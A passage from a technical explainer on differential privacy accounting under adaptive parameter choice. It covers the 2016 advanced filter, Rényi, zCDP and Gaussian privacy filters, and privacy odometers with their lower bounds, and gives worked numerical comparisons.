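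### Centring the losses

With the δ_i out of the way, each round's loss L_i lies between −ε_i and +ε_i. Its average given the earlier outputs, written μ_i, is slightly positive, and this is the drift from advanced composition. Subtracting the drift gives

M_k = Σ (L_i − μ_i), summed over rounds 1 to k.

This running total is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next round, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. A gambler's winnings from a series of fair bets are also a martingale, even if the gambler changes the stake after every bet. The analyst can likewise raise or lower ε_i, which corresponds to the stake, in response to earlier outputs, but the expected change in M in the next round is still zero.

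If M stays small, so does the total loss, because |L| ≤ |M_k| + Σμ_i. Rogers and colleagues use the bound μ_i ≤ ε_i(e^(ε_i) − 1)/2. For 100 queries at ε = 0.1, this gives a total drift of at most 0.526, slightly more than the 0.500 in the fixed-parameter formula.

### A tail bound when the variance is random

Write V = Σε_i², which measures how far M is likely to stray from zero. In round i, the step of M lies in an interval of width 2ε_i, and the analyst has chosen ε_i before the step occurs. A standard inequality for bounded random variables, applied one round at a time, then gives

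average of exp(λM − λ²V/2) ≤ 1

for every fixed number λ. This remains true when V is random.

If V were a known constant v, the probability that M reaches x would be at most exp(λ²v/2 − λx). Setting λ = x/v minimizes this bound and gives the usual tail bound, exp(−x²/(2v)). The square-root term of 5.257 in the fixed-parameter calculation comes from this tail bound.

The inequality holds only for a λ chosen beforehand, but when the analyst picks the parameters along the way, the best λ depends on V, which is unknown until the run ends. *Self-normalized processes* (de la Peña, Klass and Lai, 2004) avoids this choice by averaging the inequality over many values of λ. "Self-normalised" means scaled by a quantity from the same random process, just as Student's t-statistic divides by the sample's standard deviation rather than the population's.

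They give λ a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/β, for a constant β > 0. The averaged inequality becomes

average of √(β/(V + β)) · exp( M²/(2(V + β)) ) ≤ 1,

which no longer contains λ. A quantity that averages at most 1 exceeds 1/δ′ with probability at most δ′. So, except with probability δ′,

M² ≤ (V + β) · ( 2 ln(1/δ′) + ln(V/β + 1) ).

Compared with the bound for a known variance, V has become V + β, and there is an extra logarithm. These two additions are what the random variance costs. Rogers and colleagues use a simpler but looser version from the same 2004 paper, valid for δ′ ≤ 1/e:

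|M| ≤ √( 2(V + β) · (1 + ½ ln(V/β + 1)) · ln(1/δ′) ).

This bound applies at one fixed round k, which is enough for a filter. After the filter halts, all parameters are zero, so M and V stop changing. A bound at the last round therefore also holds when the filter halts.

### The budget sets the scale

The bound holds for any β chosen in advance, but a poor choice weakens it. If β is much larger than V, V + β is far larger than the true variance, and if β is much smaller, the logarithm is large. For V = 1 and δ′ = 5 × 10^−7, the bound on |M| has its minimum of 8.08 at β ≈ 0.285. It rises to 9.85 at β = 0.01 and to 54.3 at β = 100.

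The best β is always about V/3.5, but V is random, so the proof cannot use it. A filter has the budget ε_g to go by. Under advanced composition, a budget of ε_g pays for a V of roughly ε_g²/ln(1/δ_g), up to a constant factor. The interesting runs are those that use up most of the budget, and they all end with V near that size. Rogers and colleagues therefore set

β = ε_g² / (28.04 · ln(1/δ_g)).

They describe 28.04 as nearly optimal when k equal queries share a budget of ε√(8k ln(1/δ_g)), a rounded form of the 2010 advanced composition bound. In that case ε_g² = 8V ln(1/δ_g), so V/β = 28.04/8 = 3.505, the ratio that minimizes the bound. Another positive constant would also give a valid filter, but it would be tighter or looser depending on the run.

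A NIPS 2016 reviewer of the paper by Rogers and colleagues asked whether solving the filter's inequality for ε_g after a run would give a running bound, turning the filter into an odometer. It would not, because the β in the solution would then depend on the parameters actually used. An odometer has no preset budget to set the scale, so its bound is weaker.

### The advanced filter

The complete filter, Theorem 5.1 of the 2016 paper, applies for any ε_g > 0 and any δ_g below 1/e. With V and β as above, it computes

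K = Σ ε_i(e^(ε_i) − 1)/2 + √( 2(V + β) · (1 + ½ ln(V/β + 1)) · ln(2/δ_g) ).

It returns HALT if K > ε_g or Σδ_i > δ_g/2, and CONT otherwise.

The filter's validity follows from the earlier steps. By the tail bound with δ′ = δ_g/2, the loss of pure randomised response exceeds K with probability at most δ_g/2. The probability that any output is replaced by a "certainly" output is also at most δ_g/2. If neither happens and the filter returns CONT, then |L| ≤ K ≤ ε_g.

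Consider again 100 queries at ε = 0.1 with δ_g = 10^−6. Since K depends on ε_g through β, finding the smallest sufficient budget means solving K = ε_g numerically. The answer is ε_g ≈ 8.66:

- β = 8.66²/(28.04 × 13.82) ≈ 0.194, and V = 1.
- The square-root term is √(2 × 1.194 × 1.910 × 14.51) ≈ 8.13.
- The drift is 0.526, for a total of about 8.66.

Under the fixed-parameter theorem, the same queries require a budget of 5.76. The filter requires a larger budget but lets the analyst change the privacy parameters partway through. After 50 of the small queries, for example, the analyst could use the rest of the budget for a single query at ε ≈ 0.69.

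The next table gives the budget needed for other numbers of queries, again with ε = 0.1 and δ_g = 10^−6.

| Number of queries | Simple-addition filter | Advanced filter | Advanced composition, parameters fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.63 | 1.71 |
| 30 | 3 | 4.62 | 3.03 |
| 100 | 10 | 8.66 | 5.76 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 134 | 102.5 |

While the drift is small, the advanced filter's budget is about one and a half times the advanced composition budget, and both grow with the square root of the number of queries. The ratio falls in the last rows because the drift, which is nearly the same in both formulas, makes up more of the total.

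An extra 50% in ε means far fewer queries. A budget of 5.756 covers 100 queries planned in advance, but the advanced filter halts after 45, fewer than the 57 that simple addition would allow. With these parameters, the advanced filter needs a smaller budget than simple addition only for 74 or more queries, compared with 31 or more under a fixed plan.

The advanced filter works especially poorly for a few large queries. With a budget of ε_g = 1, it stops at even a single query above ε ≈ 0.12, although simple addition would allow one at ε = 1. For pure mechanisms, the data holder can avoid this by running the advanced filter alongside simple addition and continuing while either returns CONT. Simple addition never lets the loss exceed the budget, so including it doesn't raise the probability of the bad event.

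Most of the loss comes from the looser version of the tail bound, which multiplies the extra logarithm by ln(1/δ′) instead of adding it. With the sharper version and the same β formula, the 100 queries would need a budget of about 6.42 instead of 8.66.

Opinions differ on how much the constants matter. *DDUO* (2021), which presents a tool for tracking privacy loss as a program runs, calls them "slightly worse" than those of standard advanced composition. Whitehouse and colleagues consider them large enough to prevent practical use. The 100-query example supports the harsher judgement, because a budget that covers all 100 queries under a fixed plan runs out before the halfway point under the filter. The 2016 filter kept the square-root growth of the privacy cost even with adaptive parameters, and later filters removed most of the loss in the constants.

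## Filters that cost almost nothing: Rényi, concentrated and Gaussian accounting

The 2016 filter gives a looser bound when parameters are chosen adaptively, because it has to bound a random walk whose variance is unknown until the run ends. Feldman and Zrnic avoided that step by accounting in Rényi differential privacy (RDP), where the privacy parameters of successive steps simply add.

### The Rényi filter

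The data holder fixes an order α > 1 and a budget B before the first query. Each proposed query has an RDP parameter ρ_i at that order. The filter returns CONT if Σρ_i, including the proposed query, is at most B, and HALT otherwise. Feldman and Zrnic prove that the whole interaction is then (α, B)-RDP, even if the analyst chooses every ρ_i after seeing the earlier outputs. A plan fixed in advance with the same total has the same guarantee, so choosing the parameters adaptively does not weaken the guarantee at a fixed order.

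A two-round example shows why. The first parameter, ρ_1, is fixed because the analyst chooses it before seeing any output. The second, ρ_2, may depend on the first output, but the filter ensures that ρ_2 ≤ B − ρ_1 whatever that output was. Once the first output is known, the second mechanism is an ordinary RDP mechanism, so the average of e^((α−1)L_2) over its noise is at most e^((α−1)(B−ρ_1)).

The total loss is L_1 + L_2, so its exponential is a product. Averaging over the second round first, and then over the first, gives

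average of e^((α−1)(L_1+L_2))
≤ e^((α−1)(B−ρ_1)) · average of e^((α−1)L_1)
≤ e^((α−1)(B−ρ_1)) · e^((α−1)ρ_1) = e^((α−1)B).

This is the definition of (α, B)-RDP. The bound on the second round can move outside the average because it is the same for every first output. Swapping x and x′ gives the other direction.

For example, at order 2 with a budget of 0.05, randomised response uses 0.00996 of the budget at ε = 0.1 and 0.03935 at ε = 0.2. An analyst runs the ε = 0.1 query first and the ε = 0.2 query only if the first report is 1. Running both queries every time would give an average e^L of 1.0100 × 1.0401 = 1.0505, just under the limit of e^0.05 = 1.0513. With the analyst's rule and a true bit of 1, the average is 1.0333. The analyst continues only when the first query has increased the loss, but the first average already includes the higher values of e^L from those runs. The second query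 multiplies each of those values by at most 1.0401 on average.

Lécuyer extends the proof to any number of rounds by starting from the last. Given the earlier outputs, round n contributes a factor of at most e^((α−1)(B − ρ_1 − … − ρ_(n−1))). The analyst chose ρ_(n−1) before seeing output n − 1, so this bound doesn't depend on that output and can move outside the average over round n − 1. That round contributes at most e^((α−1)ρ_(n−1)), which cancels the ρ_(n−1) in the exponent. Repeating the step removes every ρ_i and leaves e^((α−1)B).

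Feldman and Zrnic instead follow the quantity

M_t = exp( (α−1) · Σ(L_i − ρ_i) ), summed over the first t rounds.

M starts at 1, and its expected value after the next round is never higher than its current value, which makes it a supermartingale. This means no rule for when to stop can raise its expected value above 1. The filter is such a rule, because it decides whether to allow round t + 1 from parameters already determined by the first t outputs, so the expected value of M when the filter halts is at most 1. Since Σρ_i ≤ B at that point, the expected value of e^((α−1)L) is at most e^((α−1)B).

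Lécuyer tested whether this freedom is useful in practice by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. Every ten passes through the data, the program noisily counted the training images the model classified correctly, which used some of the same privacy budget. If the count had clearly risen, the program added more noise to later training steps, so they used less of the budget. Otherwise, it reduced the noise again, down to the level of the fixed schedule. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 57.2%, against 54.6% for a fixed schedule with the same total budget. The budget saved allowed up to three times as many passes through the data.

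### Several orders at once

To convert a total of ρ at order α to (ε, δ), the analyst sets ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). The order that gives the smallest ε for a given δ depends on the mechanisms, so accounting software usually tracks many orders.

Feldman and Zrnic's extension to several orders halts as soon as any order exceeds its budget. This keeps every order within its budget on every run, so the interaction satisfies RDP at all of them. Lécuyer's version halts only once all the orders have exceeded their budgets. It sets the budget at order α to ε − ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), the largest total that still converts to the target (ε, δ) guarantee.

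Lécuyer presents the permissive rule as adding no privacy loss, but the proof has a gap. The argument above requires a single order to stay within its budget in every run. The rule ensures only that each run ends with at least one order within its budget, and that order can differ between runs.

A coin toss can break the RDP claim. Suppose the target is (6, 10^−6) and the filter tracks orders 5 and 17, whose budgets are then 2.55 and 5.14. A count with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 has an RDP parameter of 2.5 at order 5 and 8.5 at order 17, so it is within budget only at order 5. Randomised response at ε = 4 has a parameter of about 4.0 at both orders, so it is within budget only at order 17. The filter would allow either as a single query. If the analyst tosses a coin to choose between them, the whole interaction has a parameter of 3.8 at order 5 and 8.5 at order 17, which exceeds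 both budgets. It is still (6, 10^−6)-differentially private, because the coin ignores the data and each query meets the target separately. But the proof does not show this for choices that depend on earlier outputs.

One fix is to divide δ by the number of orders, so that the failure probabilities for all the orders add up to at most δ. Lécuyer's odometer does this, but the filter does not. With the 38 orders in Lécuyer's experiments, dividing δ by 38 would raise ε by ln(38)/(α − 1), or about 0.7 at order 6.

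The problem disappears under zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which bounds the Rényi divergence at every order with one parameter. A ρ_i-zCDP mechanism has divergence at most αρ_i at order α, and a zCDP budget of ρ allows a total of αρ. The α cancels, so the rule is Σρ_i ≤ ρ at every order, and all the orders halt at the same step.

This already gives a good filter for pure mechanisms. An ε_i-differentially private mechanism is (ε_i²/2)-zCDP, so the filter continues while ½Σε_i² is at most ρ. Feldman and Zrnic choose the largest ρ that converts to the target (ε, δ):

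ρ = ( √(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √(ln(1/δ)) )².

### Approximate zCDP and the (ε, δ) filter

Mechanisms with δ_i > 0 need another step because their loss can be infinite, which makes its exponential average infinite too. Whitehouse and colleagues set the rare failures aside before taking the average. Their filter uses approximate zCDP, in which the output comes from a well-behaved distribution with probability 1 − δ and from an arbitrary one with probability δ. The well-behaved distributions for two neighbouring datasets must satisfy the ρ-zCDP bounds.

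Every (ε_i, δ_i)-differentially private mechanism is δ_i-approximately (ε_i²/2)-zCDP. This follows from the reduction to randomised response in the 2016 proof, if we treat the "certainly" outputs as the rare failures that δ_i allows.

The filter keeps two totals and continues while Σρ_i ≤ ρ and Σδ_i ≤ δ″. For any sequence of outputs that the filter permits, the well-behaved parts of all the rounds have a combined weight of (1 − δ_1)(1 − δ_2)⋯ ≥ 1 − Σδ_i ≥ 1 − δ″. The supermartingale argument then applies to this part at every order, so the whole interaction is δ″-approximately ρ-zCDP.

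Converting back to (ε, δ) introduces a second failure probability δ′, which covers the chance that the well-behaved losses add up to an unusually large total. The conversion gives ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ′)) and δ = δ″ + (1 − δ″)δ′, which is at most δ′ + δ″.

In terms of the original parameters, the data holder splits δ into δ′ + δ″ before the first query, with δ′ > 0 and δ″ ≥ 0. A proposed query may run only if, with its own parameters included,

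√( 2 ln(1/δ′) · Σε_i² ) + ½Σε_i² ≤ ε  and  Σδ_i ≤ δ″.

The whole interaction is then (ε, δ)-differentially private. If every mechanism is pure, δ″ can be zero and δ′ can be all of δ.

The body of the paper by Whitehouse and colleagues states the theorem with the full δ both in the logarithm and as the bound on the sum of the δ_i, while an appendix splits δ between the two. Software should follow the appendix, because with the full δ in both places the conversion guarantees a total failure allowance of nearly 2δ instead of δ.

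For the hundred queries at ε = 0.1 with δ = 10^−6, Σε_i² = 1. The square-root term is 5.2565 and the other term is 0.5, so the filter needs a budget of 5.7565. Advanced composition with fixed parameters gives 5.7561. The filter's figure is 0.0004 higher because it replaces the exact drift for each query with the slightly larger ε_i²/2.

If each query also has δ_i = 10^−9, the δ_i add up to 10^−7. Setting δ″ to 10^−7 leaves 9 × 10^−7 for δ′, and the budget rises to 5.777. Splitting δ in half, as the 2016 filter does, would raise it to 5.887 instead.

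### What the new proof saves

The 2016 proof paid for the random variance V = Σε_i² with an extra logarithm and the constant β. But a filter can cap V. If it halts before V exceeds some v, then V ≤ v on every run, and the inequality that the 2016 proof started from gives, for the centred loss M and any fixed λ,

average of exp(λM) ≤ exp(λ²v/2).

The analyst's choices no longer appear on the right-hand side, so the proof can use the λ that is best for v. The result is the tail bound for a variance known to be v, and it also covers runs that end with a smaller V.

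Whitehouse and colleagues use this idea in a second proof of their filter. The proof bounds the loss directly, without using Rényi divergence. It measures progress by Σε_i², which they call "intrinsic time", instead of by the number of queries. The budget determines the value of Σε_i² at which the bound has to be tight.

The next table compares the budgets for pure queries, with ε_i = 0.1 and δ = 10^−6.

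| Number of queries | 2016 filter | Approximate-zCDP filter | Advanced composition, parameters fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.63 | 1.712 | 1.712 |
| 30 | 4.62 | 3.029 | 3.029 |
| 100 | 8.66 | 5.757 | 5.756 |
| 1,000 | 30.8 | 21.62 | 21.62 |
| 10,000 | 134 | 102.57 | 102.52 |

With a budget of 5.756, the new filter halts after 99 queries, while the 2016 filter halts after 45. With a budget of 5.757, an analyst who has run 50 of the small queries can use the rest on one query at ε = 0.707, which the fixed plan ruled out by capping each round at 0.1.

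For a few large queries, the filter is still worse than simple addition. With a budget of 1, it allows a single query of at most ε ≈ 0.19, compared with 0.12 under the 2016 filter. For queries at ε = 0.1, the new filter needs a smaller budget than simple addition once there are at least 31 queries, the same threshold as under a fixed plan.

Feldman and Zrnic's rule, which is the same inequality solved for Σε_i², already gave these gains for pure mechanisms. Whitehouse and colleagues improved the results for mechanisms with δ_i > 0. They point out that the earlier Rényi approach assumes pointwise privacy, where each loss stays within ε_i except with probability δ_i. Converting ordinary differential privacy to this form doubles ε_i and, at ε_i = 0.1, makes δ_i about 18 times as large.

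Doubling every ε_i quadruples Σε_i². If the hundred queries each have δ_i = 10^−10, they need a budget of 12.59 after conversion to pointwise privacy, more than the 10 that simple addition requires. The approximate-zCDP filter needs 5.758. Feldman and Zrnic had suggested extending their pure filter with the 2016 reduction to randomised response, which would also avoid this conversion. Whitehouse and colleagues worked out the details and the exact constants.

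They conclude that fully adaptive analysis comes "at almost no loss", which is true relative to the advanced composition formula. However, the exact optimum for a hundred planned queries is about 4.77, and the filter needs 5.757. Regehr and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to converting between (ε, δ) and zCDP, which discards information about each mechanism.

### The Gaussian filter

Gaussian differential privacy (GDP) avoids that translation for mechanisms that add normally distributed noise. Two groups independently found a filter for it in 2022: Koskela, Tobaben and Honkela (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, and Smith and Thakurta (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*. If each query is μ_i-GDP, the filter continues while

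Σμ_i² ≤ μ²,

and the whole interaction is μ-GDP. The rule for a fixed plan is the same.

The total of ε ≈ 4.89 for a hundred Gaussian counts therefore still holds if the analyst chose each count's noise level along the way. Accounting for the same counts in zCDP, with the simple conversion, gives 5.757. Koskela and colleagues report a similar gain for private model training, where the Gaussian filter allowed 495 steps at the same ε and δ, compared with 420 under Rényi accounting.

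Smith and Thakurta prove the result by generating the whole interaction from a single random draw. By the definition of GDP, the output of a μ_i-GDP mechanism can be produced by post-processing a normal draw with variance 1 and mean b·μ_i, where b is the secret bit. So they only need to consider an analyst who receives these draws, W_1, W_2 and so on, directly. They then show that a simulator that doesn't know b could produce all of them from one normal draw W_0 with variance 1 and mean b·μ.

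Take μ = 1 and two rounds. The simulator answers with

W_1 = μ_1·W_0 + U_1 and W_2 = μ_2·W_0 + U_2,

where U_1 and U_2 are extra normal noise with mean zero. The answers have the right means, bμ_1 and bμ_2. For their variances to be 1, U_1 needs variance 1 − μ_1² and U_2 needs variance 1 − μ_2². Both answers contain W_0, which would make them correlated, so U_1 and U_2 need a covariance of −μ_1μ_2 to cancel this. Noise with these properties exists exactly when μ_1² + μ_2² ≤ 1, which is the filter's condition.

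The simulator can draw U_1 before learning μ_2. When μ_2 arrives, the part of U_2 that U_1 doesn't determine must have variance 1 − μ_2²/(1 − μ_1²). If μ_1 = 0.6, for example, this variance is nonnegative for any μ_2 up to 0.8. For every value of W_1 and every permitted μ_2, the next answer W_2 has the required mean bμ_2 and variance 1, so the simulation still works if the analyst chooses μ_2 after seeing W_1. The construction extends to any number of rounds, and the whole record is post-processing of W_0.

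The Gaussian filter is a poor fit for several kinds of mechanism.

- **Pure mechanisms.** Randomised response at ε = 0.1 is 0.1253-GDP, not 0.1-GDP. Since the filter adds squares, the cost is higher by a factor of about π/2, and the filter allows only about 64% as many queries. A hundred of them add up to μ = 1.253, or ε ≈ 6.33 at δ = 10^−6, which is worse than the 5.757 of the approximate-zCDP filter. Regehr and colleagues recover this factor in the average case with a refined version of the filter.
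- **Subsampled mechanisms.** Private training usually applies each noisy update to a small random sample of the data, which makes it less likely that any one person affects the update. GDP gives no credit for this. Regehr and colleagues consider a mechanism that includes a person's value with probability p and then adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Its smallest valid μ is 1/σ, however small p is.
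- **Mechanisms that can fail completely.** If a mechanism has any chance of printing a raw record, no finite μ describes it. Approximate zCDP can absorb such an event in δ_i. An extension by Tran and colleagues makes a similar allowance for GDP.

Rényi accounting includes the privacy gained from subsampling, and Tran and colleagues describe it as the state of the art when parameters are fully adaptive.

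### One remaining number, one worst continuation

Koskela and colleagues' proof of the Gaussian filter shows what it has in common with the Rényi filter. After each round, they consider the δ that the interaction would reach, for a given ε, if the analyst spent the entire remaining budget on one Gaussian query. On average, this δ never rises between rounds. It starts at the value for a single Gaussian query with the full budget, so the interaction's final δ cannot exceed that value.

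The argument works because the analyst can look at earlier outputs before choosing the next query, but the same single query is the worst possible continuation whatever those outputs were. If the first query has parameter μ_1, the remaining budget is √(μ² − μ_1²), and no permitted sequence of later queries reveals more than a single Gaussian query of that size. At a fixed Rényi order α, the remaining budget is B − ρ_1, and no continuation can multiply the exponential average by more than e^((α−1)(B−ρ_1)).

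Regehr and colleagues put this in general form with a Bellman equation, the standard tool for problems that involve a series of decisions. The worst case for an interaction is the worst first query combined with the worst case of everything the filter allows afterwards. Under the Gaussian filter with budget μ, a first query of μ_1 leaves √(μ² − μ_1²), and the two combine to exactly μ for every μ_1, so the worst case equals the budget.

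A full privacy loss distribution gives a δ for every ε, so of two continuations that both fit within the budget, the first can have the larger δ at ε = 1 and the second the larger δ at ε = 3. Which is worse can then depend on the loss so far, and an analyst who has seen the first output can choose the worse one. The approximate-zCDP filter avoids this by reducing each mechanism to ε_i²/2 and δ_i before summing, but the resulting bound is looser, which accounts for the difference between 4.77 and 5.757.

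## Privacy odometers: a running bound and its unavoidable cost

Every privacy filter needs a budget before the first query, but often no one has one in mind. An analyst may want to keep asking questions until the answer is clear, then report the total privacy loss. A privacy odometer can provide that figure after every query.

### What an odometer has to guarantee

Rogers and colleagues define an odometer as a function that takes the parameters (ε_1, δ_1), …, (ε_k, δ_k) of a run and returns a number U, which may be infinite. The data holder fixes only a failure probability δ_g in advance. The odometer is valid if, for every adversary in the game with adaptive parameters, the probability that the total loss L has |L| > U is at most δ_g. To get a reading partway through a run, the data holder sets the parameters of all later rounds to zero, as with a filter.

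This definition refers only to the loss at the end of the run, but it implies a guarantee for all rounds simultaneously. The adversary chose both datasets and the mechanism, so it can compute the loss after each output. It can therefore follow any strategy and stop as soon as the loss exceeds the reading. Neither number changes after that, so if any reading is false, the final one is too. A valid odometer's guarantee must also hold against this adversary, so the probability of *ever* showing a false reading is at most δ_g. Whitehouse and colleagues write this version directly into their definition.

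A bound is easier to meet when the number of rounds is fixed, because it only has to cover the loss at the end. The advanced composition figure of 5.756 for 100 planned queries applies only to the loss after round 100. If the loss climbs very high by round 40 and then falls back below 5.756 by round 100, the bound still holds. An analyst who may stop at any time can stop at round 40, so an odometer's bound has to cover the loss at that point, even if it would have fallen later. In the example with four or seven rounds, each bound was correct on its own, but the combined claim failed too often once the analyst could choose when to stop.

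### Addition works at every round

For pure mechanisms, the running sum of the ε_i is a valid odometer, even with δ_g = 0. As with the simple-addition filter, the privacy loss L satisfies |L| ≤ ε_1 + … + ε_t after every round of every run, so the bound holds under any stopping rule.

When the δ_i are not zero, Rogers and colleagues set the reading to infinity once Σδ_i exceeds a preset cap, and reuse the coupling argument from their filter. Merged outputs are a more serious problem here than for a filter, because an odometer must bound the privacy loss itself. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, which is all a filter has to guarantee, but it can make the loss exceed ε far more often than δ allows.

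Whitehouse and colleagues therefore assume the stricter pointwise privacy for their odometers. They conjecture that the same odometers would fail under ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy, but leave the proof to future work. The excess can be tiny for a single query, but nobody has shown that it stays tiny over many queries. The numerical examples below use only pure mechanisms, which avoid the problem.

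### An adversary that waits for a bad moment

Addition gives a reading of 10 after 100 queries at ε = 0.1, and the obvious hope is for an odometer that reads about 5.76 instead. Rogers and colleagues prove that no odometer can match advanced composition in general. For small enough constant δ_g, no valid odometer has the form

Σ ε_i·(e^(ε_i) − 1)/(e^(ε_i) + 1) + o( √( Σε_i² · ln(ln(n)/δ_g) ) ),

where n is the size of the dataset. The first term is the drift. The notation o(…) means a quantity that shrinks to a negligible fraction of the expression in brackets as n grows. For a fixed δ_g, the square-root term of advanced composition is such a quantity, because it contains ln(1/δ_g) where the theorem has ln(ln(n)/δ_g).

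The adversary in the proof uses no clever queries and never changes its parameters. It runs randomised response with ε = 1/n on a single bit, for at most n rounds. After each round t it subtracts the drift from the loss so far, and it stops if the result is at least

C·ε·√( t·ln(ln(n)/δ_g) )

for a suitable constant C. If this never happens, it runs to round n.

Because ε is so small, a report is truthful only slightly more than half the time, and the centred loss behaves like a fair random walk with steps of size ε. At any one round t, the walk is above x·ε√t with probability roughly e^(−x²/2). An adversary who had to commit to a single round would therefore find the walk above ε√(2t·ln(1/δ_g)) with probability about δ_g. The adversary in this proof can look at many rounds, and the proof must show how much that helps.

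Neighbouring rounds help very little because the walk barely moves between them. Its positions after 900 and 1,000 rounds, for example, have a correlation of √0.9, or about 0.95. So the proof considers only rounds spaced geometrically, such as 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000. Of the walk's first 10,000 steps, 99% come after round 100. The spread of positions at round 100 is only a tenth of the spread at round 10,000, so the later position is almost independent of the earlier one.

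The number of such looks is proportional to ln n. A factor of 100 between looks gives three of them for n = 10^6 and six for n = 10^12. If each look has a small probability q of finding the walk too high, and there are J nearly independent looks, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − q)^J ≈ J·q.

The adversary needs this probability to be about δ_g, so q can be as small as δ_g/J. At a single look, the privacy loss exceeds ε√(2t·ln(J/δ_g)) with probability δ_g/J. Since J is proportional to ln n, this gives the theorem's threshold, up to the constant. An odometer whose square-root term grows more slowly eventually falls below that threshold, and its reading is then false whenever the adversary stops early.

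The stretches between looks are independent because they use separate coin tosses. A large rise in one stretch takes the walk over the threshold unless it started that stretch extremely low, and when the looks are widely spaced, even a fairly low start makes little difference. The published proof adds up the chances of success at the separate looks without accounting for success at an earlier look. Using the independence of the stretches fixes this gap in the proof.

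### The law of the iterated logarithm

The law of the iterated logarithm is a classical result about the same effect. For a fair random walk S_t with steps of size 1, it states that, with probability 1, S_t rises above c·√(2t·ln ln t) infinitely often if c is less than 1, and only finitely often if c is greater than 1. The inner logarithm counts the scales up to t, each of which gives the walk another chance to exceed the threshold. The outer logarithm converts that count into the threshold, as ln(J/δ_g) did above.

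A fair random walk therefore eventually crosses every fixed multiple of √t. With δ = 10^−6, advanced composition allows the privacy loss to reach 5.257·ε√t above the drift, for any number of rounds t chosen beforehand. If an analyst instead recomputes this bound after every round of randomised response, with a tiny ε and no limit on the number of rounds, the privacy loss is certain to exceed it at some point.

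That could take a very long time. By a standard approximation for random walks, the chance of a crossing within a million rounds is about 1 in 100,000, which is still ten times the failure probability the analyst would quote.

Although the theorem rules out a formula, the adversary in this example learns little. The adversary's ε values add up to at most 1 over the whole run, and for n = 10^6 the privacy loss after the last round is typically around 0.001.

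### How much separates odometers from filters

When parameters are fixed in advance, a data holder can use a composition theorem to work out the budget a plan needs, and an analyst can use the same theorem to bound the privacy loss of a finished plan. Rogers and colleagues show that one bound no longer serves both tasks when parameters are chosen adaptively, because filters can match the growth rate of advanced composition but odometers cannot.

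A filter has an advantage over an odometer because its tail bound has to be tight only at the value of V = Σε_i² where the budget runs out. An odometer's bound must be useful at every scale of V, and the adversary can exploit any scale where the bound fails.

The paper notes that data holders usually choose δ_g far below 1/n, where the gap is negligible because ln(ln(n)/δ_g) is almost the same as ln(1/δ_g). For n = 10^6, replacing ln(1/δ_g) with ln(ln(n)/δ_g) raises the square root by 37% at δ_g = 0.05, by 9% at 10^−6 and by less than 5% at 10^−12. For any realistic setting, then, the theorem does not rule out an odometer whose bound is only slightly larger than that of advanced composition. The first odometer's bound was much larger, for other reasons.

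### The 2016 odometer

The tail bound behind the 2016 filter also gives a valid odometer for any constant β fixed before the first query. But an odometer has no budget on which to base the choice of β, and with a single β the bound is loose at most scales of V, partly because of the extra logarithm, ln(V/β + 1).

Rogers and colleagues use many values of β at once:

1. They take the grid 1/n², 2/n², 4/n², …, 1. For n = 10^6 it has about 40 values.
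2. They divide half of δ_g equally among the grid values, so that all the bounds hold together except with probability δ_g/2. The other half covers the δ_i.
3. When V lies between 1/n² and 1, the odometer uses the largest β on the grid that doesn't exceed V. Then V is at most 2β, which keeps the extra logarithm below ln 3.

The reading for V between 1/n² and 1 is

Σ ε_i(e^(ε_i) − 1)/2 + 2√( V · (1 + ln √3) · ln(4 log_2(n)/δ_g) ).

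Dividing δ_g among roughly 2·log_2(n) scales puts log n inside the logarithm, as the lower bound requires. The odometer's growth rate is worse than advanced composition's by a factor of at most √(ln ln n), so its bound matches the lower bound up to constants.

The grid starts at 1/n² because smaller values of V come from useless queries. If ε_i is below 1/(10n), changing all n records one after another shifts the output probabilities by a factor of at most e^0.1, so the output is nearly independent of the data. A data holder who knows that the first query will have a larger ε can start the grid higher and divide δ_g among fewer scales.

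For the 100 queries at ε = 0.1, with n = 10^6 and δ_g = 10^−6, V is exactly 1. The logarithm is 18.19, so the second term is 2√(1.549 × 18.19) ≈ 10.62. Adding the drift of 0.53 gives a reading of about 11.1, which is worse than the 10 from adding up the ε values.

An analyst with pure queries can report the smaller of the two readings after each round and keep the total failure probability at δ_g. Choosing the smaller of two bounds normally adds their failure probabilities, but the sum of the privacy parameters is always a valid bound for pure queries, so the smaller reading can be false only when the advanced one is. After 100 queries the analyst reports 10.

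When V is outside the range from 1/n² to 1, the published formula falls back on β = 1/n² and becomes much looser. One more query at ε = 0.1 brings V to 1.01 and raises the reading from 11.1 to 23.9. As a result, this odometer doesn't improve on simply adding the ε values until about 640 queries.

Much of this is avoidable. The proof establishes that the bounds for all 40 values of β are valid simultaneously, so the odometer could evaluate each of them and report the smallest. After 100 queries that would give about 9.6, slightly below the bound from addition, and the jump at the next query would disappear.

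### Three tighter odometers

Whitehouse and colleagues replace the 2016 tail bound with inequalities designed to hold at all rounds. These are based on Ville's inequality: a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. For example, a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin and cannot go into debt has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 coins. If the chance were higher, the gambler could plan to leave on reaching 100 coins and would finish with more than one coin on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

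For the centred loss M and any fixed λ > 0, exp(λM − λ²V/2) is a supermartingale that starts at 1. Applying Ville's inequality and taking logarithms gives, at every round,

M ≤ ln(1/δ′)/λ + λV/2,

except with probability δ′. As V grows, this bound is a straight line. The remaining allowance δ″ = δ − δ′ covers the δ_i, and all three odometers read infinity once Σδ_i would exceed it. They also add V/2 for the drift.

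The filter odometer uses one such line. The analyst picks a value y of V at which the reading should be tightest, which fixes λ = √(2 ln(1/δ′)/y). The reading is

½√(2y·ln(1/δ′)) + ½V·√(2 ln(1/δ′)/y) + ½V.

At V = y this equals the bound that the approximate-zCDP filter uses, so the odometer's bound is no looser there. At every other value of V, the line lies above the curve.

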